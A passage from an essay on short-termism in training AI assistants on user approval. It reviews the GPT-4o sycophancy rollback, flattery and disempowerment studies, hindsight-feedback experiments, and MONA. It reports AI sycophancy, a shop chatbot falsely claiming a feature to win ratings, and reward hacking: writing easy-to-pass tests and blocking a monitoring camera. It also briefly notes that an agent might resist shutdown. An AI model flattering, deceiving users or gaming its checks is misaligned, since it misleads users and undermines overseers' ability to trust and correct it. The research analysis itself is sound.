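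The developer is more like a salaried manager than the assistant is. It earns revenue, and Anderson and colleagues argue that usage-based pricing and retention goals reward it for keeping users satisfied now. It also decides how much users' approval counts in training, much as a board decides how much of a bonus depends on this year's profit. A developer that judges its own work by early approval can overvalue short-term results both when it trains the assistant and when it decides whether to release it.

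### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI made both mistakes with an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. It finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The company said the new version had become noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it aimed to please the user, including by validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

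The update had introduced a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In an invented example, a candid answer scores 8 out of 10 on the main signal and 5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 7 and 9. If ratings count for 10% of the total, the candid answer wins by 7.7 to 7.2. If they count for 30%, the flattering answer wins by 7.6 to 7.1. The two answers tie at 20%, so a change that looks harmless alone can reverse the result if another change has already brought the weight close to that point.

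Before the release, OpenAI ran an *A/B test*, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared its results with those of the old version. The test measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences between paired answers and patterns of use, and the results were good. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users seemed to like it. The A/B test was not an independent check, because it measured much the same approval that the training had just rewarded.

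*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the company's first explanation for the model's sycophancy, which was that OpenAI had "focused too much on short-term feedback". This is plausible but unproven, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data. The company called its finding an "early assessment" and published no figures for the weight on user ratings or for the rise in sycophancy. It also had an incentive to describe the episode as a technical error in weighting, though its admission that it had overruled its testers counts in favour of its account.

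OpenAI noticed the problem within days, partly through user feedback. Some kinds of flattery are obvious once enough people see them. The episode shows that an approval-based test can mislead a developer, but it provides little evidence about harm that takes months to appear.

### Flattery and willingness to apologise

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured how often assistants flatter and how flattery affects people. *Science* published it in March 2026, according to HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026). The figures below come from the 2025 preprint.

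The researchers first tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts where the top comment said yes. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases. That is a poor record, but the test doesn't measure how often the same models blame people who did nothing wrong, because the selection left out such cases.

They also used more than 6,000 statements that mention potentially harmful behaviour, such as deception or irresponsibility. Among answers that explicitly took a side, the models endorsed the user's action 47% of the time. A typical model took a side in about 1,400 answers, so it explicitly endorsed the action for roughly one statement in ten. Some of the other answers may have endorsed the behaviour by going along with it, which is harder to measure reliably.

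Two experiments then looked at the effect on people. In the first, 804 participants imagined themselves in a dispute taken from the Reddit forum and read an AI's answer saying they were either right or wrong. In the second, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's behaviour as either reasonable and justified or unreasonable and unjustified.

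| Difference with the approving AI, relative to the disapproving one | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the answers | +9% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | +13% | +13% |

Participants also trusted the approving AI more. They used words such as "objective" and "fair" to describe it about as often as other participants did for the disapproving one. If users cannot tell which answers are flattering, they can't rate them lower, and their ratings will still favor flattery.

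However, the experiments had no neutral AI, so participants may have liked approval or may have disliked an assistant that kept telling them they were wrong. If a balanced assistant had scored as well as the approving one, the ratings would give developers no reason to favour flattery.

The researchers asked about intentions straight after the conversation and didn't check whether anyone later apologised. In the first experiment, forum readers had judged that the person was in the wrong, so apologising was probably the better course. In the second, the disputes were ambiguous and nobody had judged them, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The study shows that approval and willingness to make amends can move in opposite directions. This makes later harm likely, but the study didn't measure it.

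### Ratings of potentially harmful conversations

Sharma and colleagues used real conversations and ratings to study what they call *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation leads people to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that aren't really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. In one pattern, users asked Claude to write messages to a romantic partner and sent them unchanged.

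Another AI model classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, and severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean 76,000 cases daily.

The researchers examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated over the previous year or so. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, for all three kinds of risk. When the text showed that the harm had actually occurred, ratings fell well below average if the user had acted against her own values, for instance by sending a scripted message and regretting it, but stayed above average if she had come to hold a false belief.

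The first result partly follows from the method, because the researchers detected regret from what users wrote, and someone who writes that she regrets following the advice is unlikely to click thumbs-up. It still fits the idea that people rate advice differently once they have seen what it led to. The second result is more troubling, because a person who has accepted a conspiracy theory may never recognise the mistake and could give another thumbs-up if asked again a month later.

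These comparisons are between conversations, so they don't show how the same user would have rated a different answer. People who come to an assistant for validation may also rate it more generously, whatever it says. The data cover only Claude users who chose to leave a rating. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, though the findings are not favorable to Claude.

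The study also tested whether the preferences in users' ratings carry over into training, which Cheng and colleagues had only inferred. The researchers wrote 360 prompts to elicit disempowering answers, collected 32 answers to each from a Claude model, and used a preference model to select the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger groups. If the preference model had learned to reward disempowering answers, their share of the selected answers should have risen as the groups grew, but it barely changed.

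That weakens the simplest version of the argument, in which training automatically produces more of the harmful answers users like. Anthropic had trained this preference model to favour honest and harmless answers as well as helpful ones, which may have offset users' preference for harmful ones. But the model didn't steer the assistant away from disempowering answers either, and the prompts were synthetic, so the result may not hold for ordinary use.

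### Following advice without feeling better

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) came closest to measuring a later benefit. In this randomised trial of 2,302 people representative of the British population, some participants talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, careers or relationships, and 75% of them later said they had followed its advice. Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* reports that the figure was still 60% for severe problems and high-stakes recommendations.

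The researchers asked about well-being right after the conversation and again about two weeks later. They found no significant lasting gain compared with people who had a casual conversation with the AI.

This doesn't show that the advice was bad. Someone who follows a suggestion to update her CV may be better off in a year without feeling any different in two weeks, and the trial covered a single conversation. Some participants may also have reported following the advice when they had only meant to. The main lesson is that developers could be misled if they replaced ratings with a measure of whether people follow advice. In this trial, three-quarters of participants reported following the advice, without any measurable improvement in well-being.

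### The "alignment myopia" argument

Google researchers Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) make these concerns into a general argument in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*. Alignment means making an AI system behave as people intend. They define *alignment myopia* as a narrow focus on people's immediate preferences with too little attention to longer-term consequences.

Their paper reviews earlier research and has no new data. It compares the immediate benefits of AI with possible later costs to thinking skills, relationships, emotional well-being, and people's sense of identity and control over their lives. In one study it cites, which followed cancer specialists for a year, AI first made them more productive and then gradually eroded their expertise. But the paper also cites evidence that practising a difficult conversation with an AI can make people more confident in the real one,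 and that carefully designed AI tutors can support learning over time.

The review shows that AI assistants can have later harms that an immediate rating would often miss, but it does not show that training on ratings causes them. The cancer specialists might have lost the same skills with an assistant trained only to be accurate, because people get worse at work they no longer do. Showing short-termism would require further evidence, for example that an assistant which first asked for the doctor's own opinion would have served her better but received lower ratings because it slowed her down.

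Losing a skill also doesn't always harm the user. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. Some of the review's larger claims, such as a decline in society's shared knowledge, are still mostly speculation, and are sometimes worded that way.

Denton and colleagues accept that training is only one cause of the harms they describe, and that later outcomes are hard to trace to particular answers. They propose that developers train on signals from whole conversations and from months or years of use, and that they balance immediate usefulness against later well-being. They don't test any such method in the paper. They also raise the problem of paternalism, since what a user wants may differ from what a developer thinks is good for them, and people disagree about what a good life is.

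Their account of recommendation systems, which choose what people see on social media, also suggests that a later signal can be just as misleading as an early one if it measures the wrong thing. Platforms found that clicks were a poor guide to what users valued, and many moved to longer-term measures such as whether people kept coming back. But people also come back to things they wish they used less.

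### When an immediate rating is good enough

For many requests, the user can see at once whether the answer worked. A person who asks for a spreadsheet formula, for example, can see right away that it adds up the wrong column. Anderson and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of training on approval, say it works well when people can judge success immediately, as when they ask for a clear explanation or working code. OpenAI similarly says of its own ratings that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

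Software development made up about 40% of the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, and fewer than 1% of those carried a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. These figures cover only harm to beliefs, values and choices, so they miss problems such as a program that runs perfectly today but is very hard to change next year. A user who can't read the code is still likely to rate it highly.

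Raters' high overall accuracy can also hide the kinds of requests they usually judge wrongly. Suppose 90 requests in 100 are easy to judge, and raters pick the better answer 90% of the time. In the other 10, the better answer is unwelcome, and they pick it only 40% of the time. Overall, the raters are right 85% of the time, but on those 10 requests they do worse than chance.

Approval doesn't always mislead, even for personal advice. *When AI Gives Advice* reports two studies, with 210 participants, in which experts ranked AI advice above the most popular Reddit replies, both overall and on effectiveness. The experts' judgements are better informed than an ordinary user's, but they were also made before anyone had tried the advice. Users exercise some judgement too. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice that an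 AI had justified badly.

Financial advice is perhaps the best counterexample to the claim that training on approval always favours immediate pleasure, because saving means giving up something now for a later benefit. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* reports that following the AI's advice would bring people closer to the saving and investing that standard economic models recommend. The advice had faults, such as adjusting too little when someone's income changed. Stanford's business school reports that most simulated users who followed an AI's advice had built up meaningful savings after the age of 30, while about 40% of the real people who wrote the prompts had less than $10,000. Real savers may not follow the advice as closely as the simulated users, who did whatever the AI told them.

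## Which remedies carry over to AI assistants

Boards lengthen an executive's horizon by waiting for better evidence before they reward her and by keeping some of her money at risk in the meantime. A developer can also wait for better evidence about an assistant's answers, but the assistant has no money to put at risk.

### Pay, penalties and delayed ratings

Pay works by making an agent's self-interest serve the principal, but AI agents arguably have no self-interest, as Kolt (2025) points out in *Governing AI Agents*. He quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who write that "robots don't necessarily care about money". A developer might manage to make an AI agent care about money, but the philosopher Matthew Oliver, whom Kolt also quotes, warns that this would create a conflict of interest whenever the program worked for somebody else. The developer would then have created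 the problem that pay contracts try to solve, which boards face because they have to hire people.

Deferral partly carries over to AI assistants. A developer can collect a rating weeks or months after an answer, attach it to that answer and use it in training. Like a deferred bonus, this delayed rating lets later results count, but it avoids most of the bonus's drawbacks. Unlike the bank's head of lending, an assistant needs no extra pay for waiting or for bearing the risk of bad luck, and a developer can average out luck over thousands of conversations. However, the assistant keeps giving uncorrected answers in the meantime, and the developer may have replaced it by the time the rating arrives.

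Clawbacks carry over less well. The nearest equivalent is to retrain an assistant or withdraw it, as OpenAI did with its flattering update. This is more thorough than a clawback in one respect, since it changes every copy at once and there is no money to recover. But an executive who knows the board may take back her bonus has a reason to be careful in advance, whereas retraining only corrects a fault after somebody has found it. Kolt adds that shutting down an AI agent may be expensive if a business depends on it, and difficult if the agent can resist. Withdrawing an assistant also doesn't help people who have already acted on its advice, such as the man who decided not to apologise to his sister.

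Clawbacks exist partly because an agent's losses stop at zero while the principal's continue. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, show that software can face the same mismatch. In their example, an assistant earns points for a user's satisfaction, and the user leaves if the total falls to zero. The assistant has 10 points and one answer left. A moderate answer has a 90% chance of gaining 10 points and a 10% chance of losing 20, while a bold one has a 95% chance of gaining 10 and a 5% chance of losing 100. The moderate answer is better for the user, with an average gain of 7 points against 4.5. But the assistant can lose only the 10 points it has, so its own average gain is 9 points from the bold answer and 8 from the moderate one. A developer can correct this by counting the whole loss in the score, which is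 much easier than recovering pay from a former executive.

The advice to use weak incentives probably carries over best. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a fixed wage suits a builder only because he does some careful work without a bonus. An assistant meets that condition because it learns from good example answers before anyone rates it. A developer can therefore give users' ratings little weight and still have a working assistant.

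Incentives are also the wrong remedy for many failures. Kolt gives the example of a customer-service agent that gets a company's policy wrong because its training never covered the situation. A bonus would not give the agent the competence it lacks. A later result could still reveal the mistake, so it is better to treat delayed ratings as information for the developer than as a reward for the assistant.

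### An experiment with simulated consequences

The drawback of a delayed rating is the wait. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried to avoid it by using one AI model to simulate what happens after a conversation with another model. A rating given after the rater sees an answer's consequences, real or simulated, is called *hindsight feedback*.

The researchers built chatbots for an online shop, a restaurant guide and a course adviser. In each conversation, a customer had to choose among three options, such as three televisions. Every option had a price and eight other features. The chatbot could see all of these, but the customer had to ask about them. The customer had one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution, and in some versions also wanted the lowest price.

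Liang and colleagues scored each purchase by its "true utility":

- 0 if the customer bought nothing;
- −1 if the purchase lacked the required feature;
- otherwise, the lowest price of any option with that feature, divided by the price the customer paid.

One customer wanted an 8K television. The shop had two, at $1,860 and $1,438, and a third set at $1,010 with no stated resolution. Buying the $1,438 set would score 1, and buying the $1,860 one would score 0.77. A chatbot that had learned from immediate ratings said the $1,010 set had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it. A chatbot that had learned from hindsight feedback recommended the $1,438 set.

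The chatbots were small open models from Meta, with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A larger model, with 70 billion, simulated the customer, the outcome, and the customer's judgment of which of two shops had served it better. The researchers trained a chatbot in each setting on 10,000 such comparisons. In one version, the simulated customer compared the shops straight after the conversations. In another, it first learned whether the product it had bought met its requirement.

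The results below are for the shop and the 7-billion-parameter model, and they cover two training methods. PPO has the chatbot write new answers and scores them with a preference model. DPO learns directly from a fixed set of comparisons.

| Training method | Feedback | Average rating (−1 to 1) | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
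| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Under immediate feedback, ratings rose during training while true utility fell. An average true utility of −0.71 means that at least 71 in every 100 simulated customers bought something without the feature they needed, which was worse than buying nothing. With simulated outcomes, ratings and true utility rose together, though 0.18 is still much closer to the score for buying nothing than to the score for buying well. The restaurant and course chatbots showed the same pattern.

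Liang and colleagues attribute the result to who makes the forecast. A customer who rates a chatbot before the television arrives is predicting how happy she will be with the television. Her prediction rests on what the chatbot has just told her, so the chatbot can raise its rating by misleading her. A simulator that never reads the conversation can't be misled this way. Even a poor simulator seems to help. When the researchers used the chatbot's own small model as the simulator, true utility under PPO was 0.12, not far below the 0.18 with the large one.

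This argument covers errors the assistant might cause, but not errors the simulator already has. If a simulator wrongly predicted that estranged relatives always forgive each other, training would teach the assistant to recommend reconciliation to everyone, including people with good reasons to stay away.

The researchers also work out how much a rater misses by looking only N steps ahead. If each step counts γ times as much as the one before, the steps she doesn't see can change the comparison between two assistants by at most

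γ^(N+1) × (best possible step − worst possible step) / (1 − γ).

If a step is a month and the discount factor γ is 0.95, a rater who sees one year ahead could still miss about half of the largest possible difference, and one who sees five years ahead could miss about 5%. For a television, one step is enough, because the customer learns the resolution when she switches it on. Career advice needs a much longer simulation, in which errors are likely to build up.

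### Real people in the shop

The researchers then had 200 Americans shop with a chatbot trained on one kind of feedback or the other. Each person took part in one of ten shopping scenarios, chose questions from a short menu and read answers that the chatbot had generated earlier. After deciding whether to buy, participants rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement and had the chance to return it. Finally, everyone gave a second rating.

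| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally before they learned the outcome, although one left its average customer worse off than if she had bought nothing. The developer of such a chatbot would have seen nothing wrong in its ratings. This experiment tracked the results of people's choices, whereas the experiments on flattery measured only what people intended to do.

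However, the result came from a game in which the products didn't exist, the researchers assigned the requirements, and participants earned $1.10 for about five minutes' work. Immediate ratings were also especially likely to fail in this setting, because the chatbot knew facts that the customer couldn't check. A person who asks for a spreadsheet formula can check the answer much more easily.

The simulated customers may not behave like real ones either. In a separate check, the majority of 30 people preferred the same shop as the simulated customer in all ten scenarios. That is encouraging, but this result would happen about one time in five if the rate of agreement were only 85%. The models are also small and old. A more capable model might simulate consequences better, but it might also be better at finding the simulator's mistakes.

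Hindsight feedback penalised the chatbot's false statements but not its omissions. In one case, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but a chatbot trained on hindsight feedback mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it and scored 0.81. She could learn that it had the racks she wanted but not that a cheaper machine had them too, so she had no reason to mark the chatbot down. The researchers also tried showing the rater every option, which is possible in a simulated shop, but in real life people rarely learn what the option they turned down would have been like.

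Training in the shop had some effect on other tasks. On one set of tests for invented facts, accuracy rose from 0.44 to 0.50 after hindsight training, compared with 0.43 after immediate feedback. The training seems to have done little to stop the model from shifting its answers to suit a user's stated preference. Its score on a measure of this, where lower is better, fell only from 0.685 to 0.667.

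### Asking users again

Asking users to judge real consequences would avoid the simulator's mistakes. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes collecting users' judgements a second time, after they have had a chance to act. Its tool, BITE, is a browser extension that detects when somebody asks ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini about one of nine subjects, such as travel or shopping, and asks for a rating. If a related email arrives later, such as a hotel booking, BITE shows the user the old conversation and asks for another rating. BITE collects this information but does not train any model.

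Eight people used the tool for two weeks. It recorded 182 of their conversations, and they rated 71 of these twice, on average 44 hours apart. Trust changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of them. One participant had passed on ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy to colleagues with complete confidence, and one of them explained that the policy no longer existed. Others raised their ratings, including a participant who read several papers after a conversation about a school project and decided that the answer was more accurate and relevant than he had first thought.

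The study shows that the method can work, but gives little evidence about how often first ratings are wrong. Of the five measures, only trust passed the usual test for statistical significance, and it did so narrowly. If nothing had changed, five independent tests would produce at least one such result about 23% of the time. Most of the conversations were about homework, and an email is weak evidence that anyone followed the advice. People may also become more critical simply because someone asks them to think again.

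Later ratings are prone to hindsight bias, which Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge they could not rule out. People who know how something turned out tend to believe it was predictable, and so mark down advice that was sensible when they received it. Luck would average out over many ratings if people blamed bad results as much as they praised good ones, but they may not. Suppose a training course pays off for 70% of those who take it. If users rate the advice +1 when it works and −3 when it fails, the average is −0.2, and the assistant will learn to stop recommending a course that helps most people.

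### The record of recommendation systems

Social media companies have already tried replacing an early signal with a later one by moving from clicks to retention (whether people keep using the platform). According to Denton and colleagues, the new measures often failed to reduce problems such as addiction and damaged relationships, and sometimes made them worse.

The companies had lengthened the period without changing whose results they measured. Retention benefits the platform whether or not users are glad to be there. Suppose one version of an app keeps 70 of every 100 users for a year, and 30 of those 70 wish they had left. Another keeps 60, of whom 10 wish they had left. The first version scores better on retention, although only 40 people are glad to be using it, compared with 50 for the second.

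An AI developer could easily repeat this mistake. People in the flattery experiments were more willing to return to the approving AI, so training on return visits would reward flattery too. Asking users directly is better in principle. According to Denton and colleagues, some platforms have tried to measure well-being from users' own reports, but measuring it over the long term is still an unsolved problem.

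### Obstacles to using real outcomes

Many things besides an assistant affect a user's well-being. If a more candid assistant raised users' well-being scores after a year by one hundredth of a standard deviation, a developer would have to randomly assign about 157,000 users to each of two versions to detect the effect reliably. A large developer has enough users to run this test on a whole version of its assistant, but not on each of the many answers that training compares. Real outcomes are therefore more useful for deciding whether to release a version than for training one.

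Even then the results may come too late. If a developer replaces its assistant every few months, a year-long trial comparing two versions will end after both are out of use. The trial could still show which early signs predict a good outcome, as a surrogate index does, and the developer could use those signs to judge the next version. But that works only if the new version doesn't learn to produce the signs without the benefits. Denton and colleagues add that studies following people over time are hard to scale up, and that the findings usually appear after the developer has built the model and rarely influence its training.

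Outcome data are also private. To learn what people did after a conversation, BITE has to read their email and record their browsing. It stores that record on the user's computer and asks for permission each time, covering only the period between the conversation and the email. Three of the eight participants still wanted finer control, such as approving individual pages. A company that followed users for a year to see whether they had made peace with their relatives would hold information that many of them would rather keep private. The people who agreed to share it might also differ from everyone else.

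The hardest question is what counts as a good outcome. In the simulated shop, the customer said exactly what she needed, so nobody had to decide for her. The man who missed his sister's wedding gave no such instruction. In a year, he might be glad he never apologised, and his sister might not be. Denton and colleagues say that developers should state whose welfare they are trying to improve, over what period and by which values. Asking the user to judge later is less paternalistic than imposing a developer's idea of a good life, but it fails when the advice has changed the standards the user judges by.

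### The case for keeping training short-sighted

The most serious objection is that a longer horizon can make an AI system more dangerous. When training rewards a distant result, the system may learn a multi-step plan that reaches the result in a way nobody intended, even though each step looks harmless. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call this "multi-step reward hacking" in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

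In one of their experiments, a language model first wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program, and its reward depended on whether the program passed. Ordinary training gave the tests credit for the final reward, so the model learned to write tests that were easy to pass. In ordinary training, the credit for a step at time t is

r(t) + γ × r(t+1) + γ² × r(t+2) + …

where r is the reward at each step. Under MONA, the credit is

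r(t) + the evaluator's approval of that step.

Under MONA, an evaluator looks ahead and judges whether each step is a good idea, but the system gets no credit for what happens later. Suppose a model writes tests for its own program, which passes thorough tests 60% of the time and trivial ones every time. Ignoring the discount, ordinary training gives thorough tests an average credit of 0.6 and trivial tests 1. If the evaluator scores thorough tests at 0.9 and trivial ones at 0.2, MONA favours the thorough ones. The evaluator only has to recognise a poor set of tests, even if it hasn't guessed that the model might cheat.

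In another experiment, a simple program moved boxes into a hole monitored by a camera. The designers wanted it to move only one, but it earned a point for each box until the camera detected one in the hole. Ordinary training taught it to block the camera and then push in more boxes. When trained with MONA, it moved only one.

The same thing could happen with advice. Suppose a developer rewards an assistant for users' reported satisfaction after a year. The assistant could score well by giving good advice, but also by lowering people's expectations in January or encouraging them to drop friends who would question the advice. An executive with shares locked up for five years has a similar reason to prepare flattering results for year five, but a board might notice her preparations. Training across millions of users could produce such a method without anyone planning it. Under MONA, the reward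 for a January answer depends only on the evaluator's judgment in January, so the assistant gains nothing by manipulating the December rating.

MONA's weakness is that the system can't learn anything whose value its evaluator doesn't see. An evaluator who relied on the Air Force Academy's calculus exam would have disapproved of the academy's more experienced instructors, and only grades in later courses could have corrected the mistake. The experiments used small tasks designed to contain a loophole. They show that MONA can close such a loophole, but they don't measure how much useful learning it would prevent in an ordinary assistant.

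Hindsight feedback and MONA both try to stop an AI system from influencing the judgement that trains it. Liang and colleagues give the rater an independent account of the consequences, because the chatbot can mislead her when she forecasts them herself. In MONA, Farquhar and colleagues rely on the rater's forecast instead, because the system may have manipulated the consequences. MONA doesn't help with flattery if the evaluator is an ordinary user, since he would approve of the flattering answer. It needs an evaluator who knows better than the user does, perhaps an expert with time to check.

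The two ideas could work together. An independent simulator could show an expert what an answer is likely to lead to, and the expert could then score that answer alone. The difference between the two is small in the simulated shop, where the chatbot has only one conversation and all that follows is a purchase. It would matter more in a simulation of many conversations with the same assistant, where early advice could prepare the user to be pleased later. Rewarding each answer separately is safer there, even though it would lose some good advice that only helps over time.

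### The developer's own horizon

All of these methods take a developer time and money, and some of them lower the ratings it sees first. In the shop, the chatbot with hindsight training was better for simulated customers, but its average rating was 0.41 instead of 0.97. A product team whose bonuses depended on this quarter's ratings would have little reason to release it.

The human remedies apply directly to the people who run the developer, because they care about money. Suppose one version of an assistant keeps 62 of every 100 new users for three months and 40 for two years, while a more candid version keeps 60 and 45. A team judged after three months will release the first version, but it would release the second if part of its bonus depended on the two-year figure. Reputation may also restrain developers more than it restrains their products. Kolt cites an argument by Assaf Jacob and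 Roy Shapira that companies producing AI systems may be highly sensitive to damage to their reputation.

But suppose the flattering version keeps more users at both dates, because people never connect a lasting quarrel with the advice that prolonged it. Then even a patient developer would release it, and its shareholders would gain while its users lost. Similarly, a bank's shareholders can profit from risks that taxpayers bear, and deferring bonuses for longer would do little to solve that problem. Somebody has to make the developer bear part of the loss, which is one reason Kolt wants liability rules for AI agents. Such rules would need evidence of harm, which a developer could gather more easily than a board can judge a cancelled project. It could keep a small, randomly chosen group of consenting users on a version trained without user ratings and let outside researchers compare them with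 users of the flattering version a year later.
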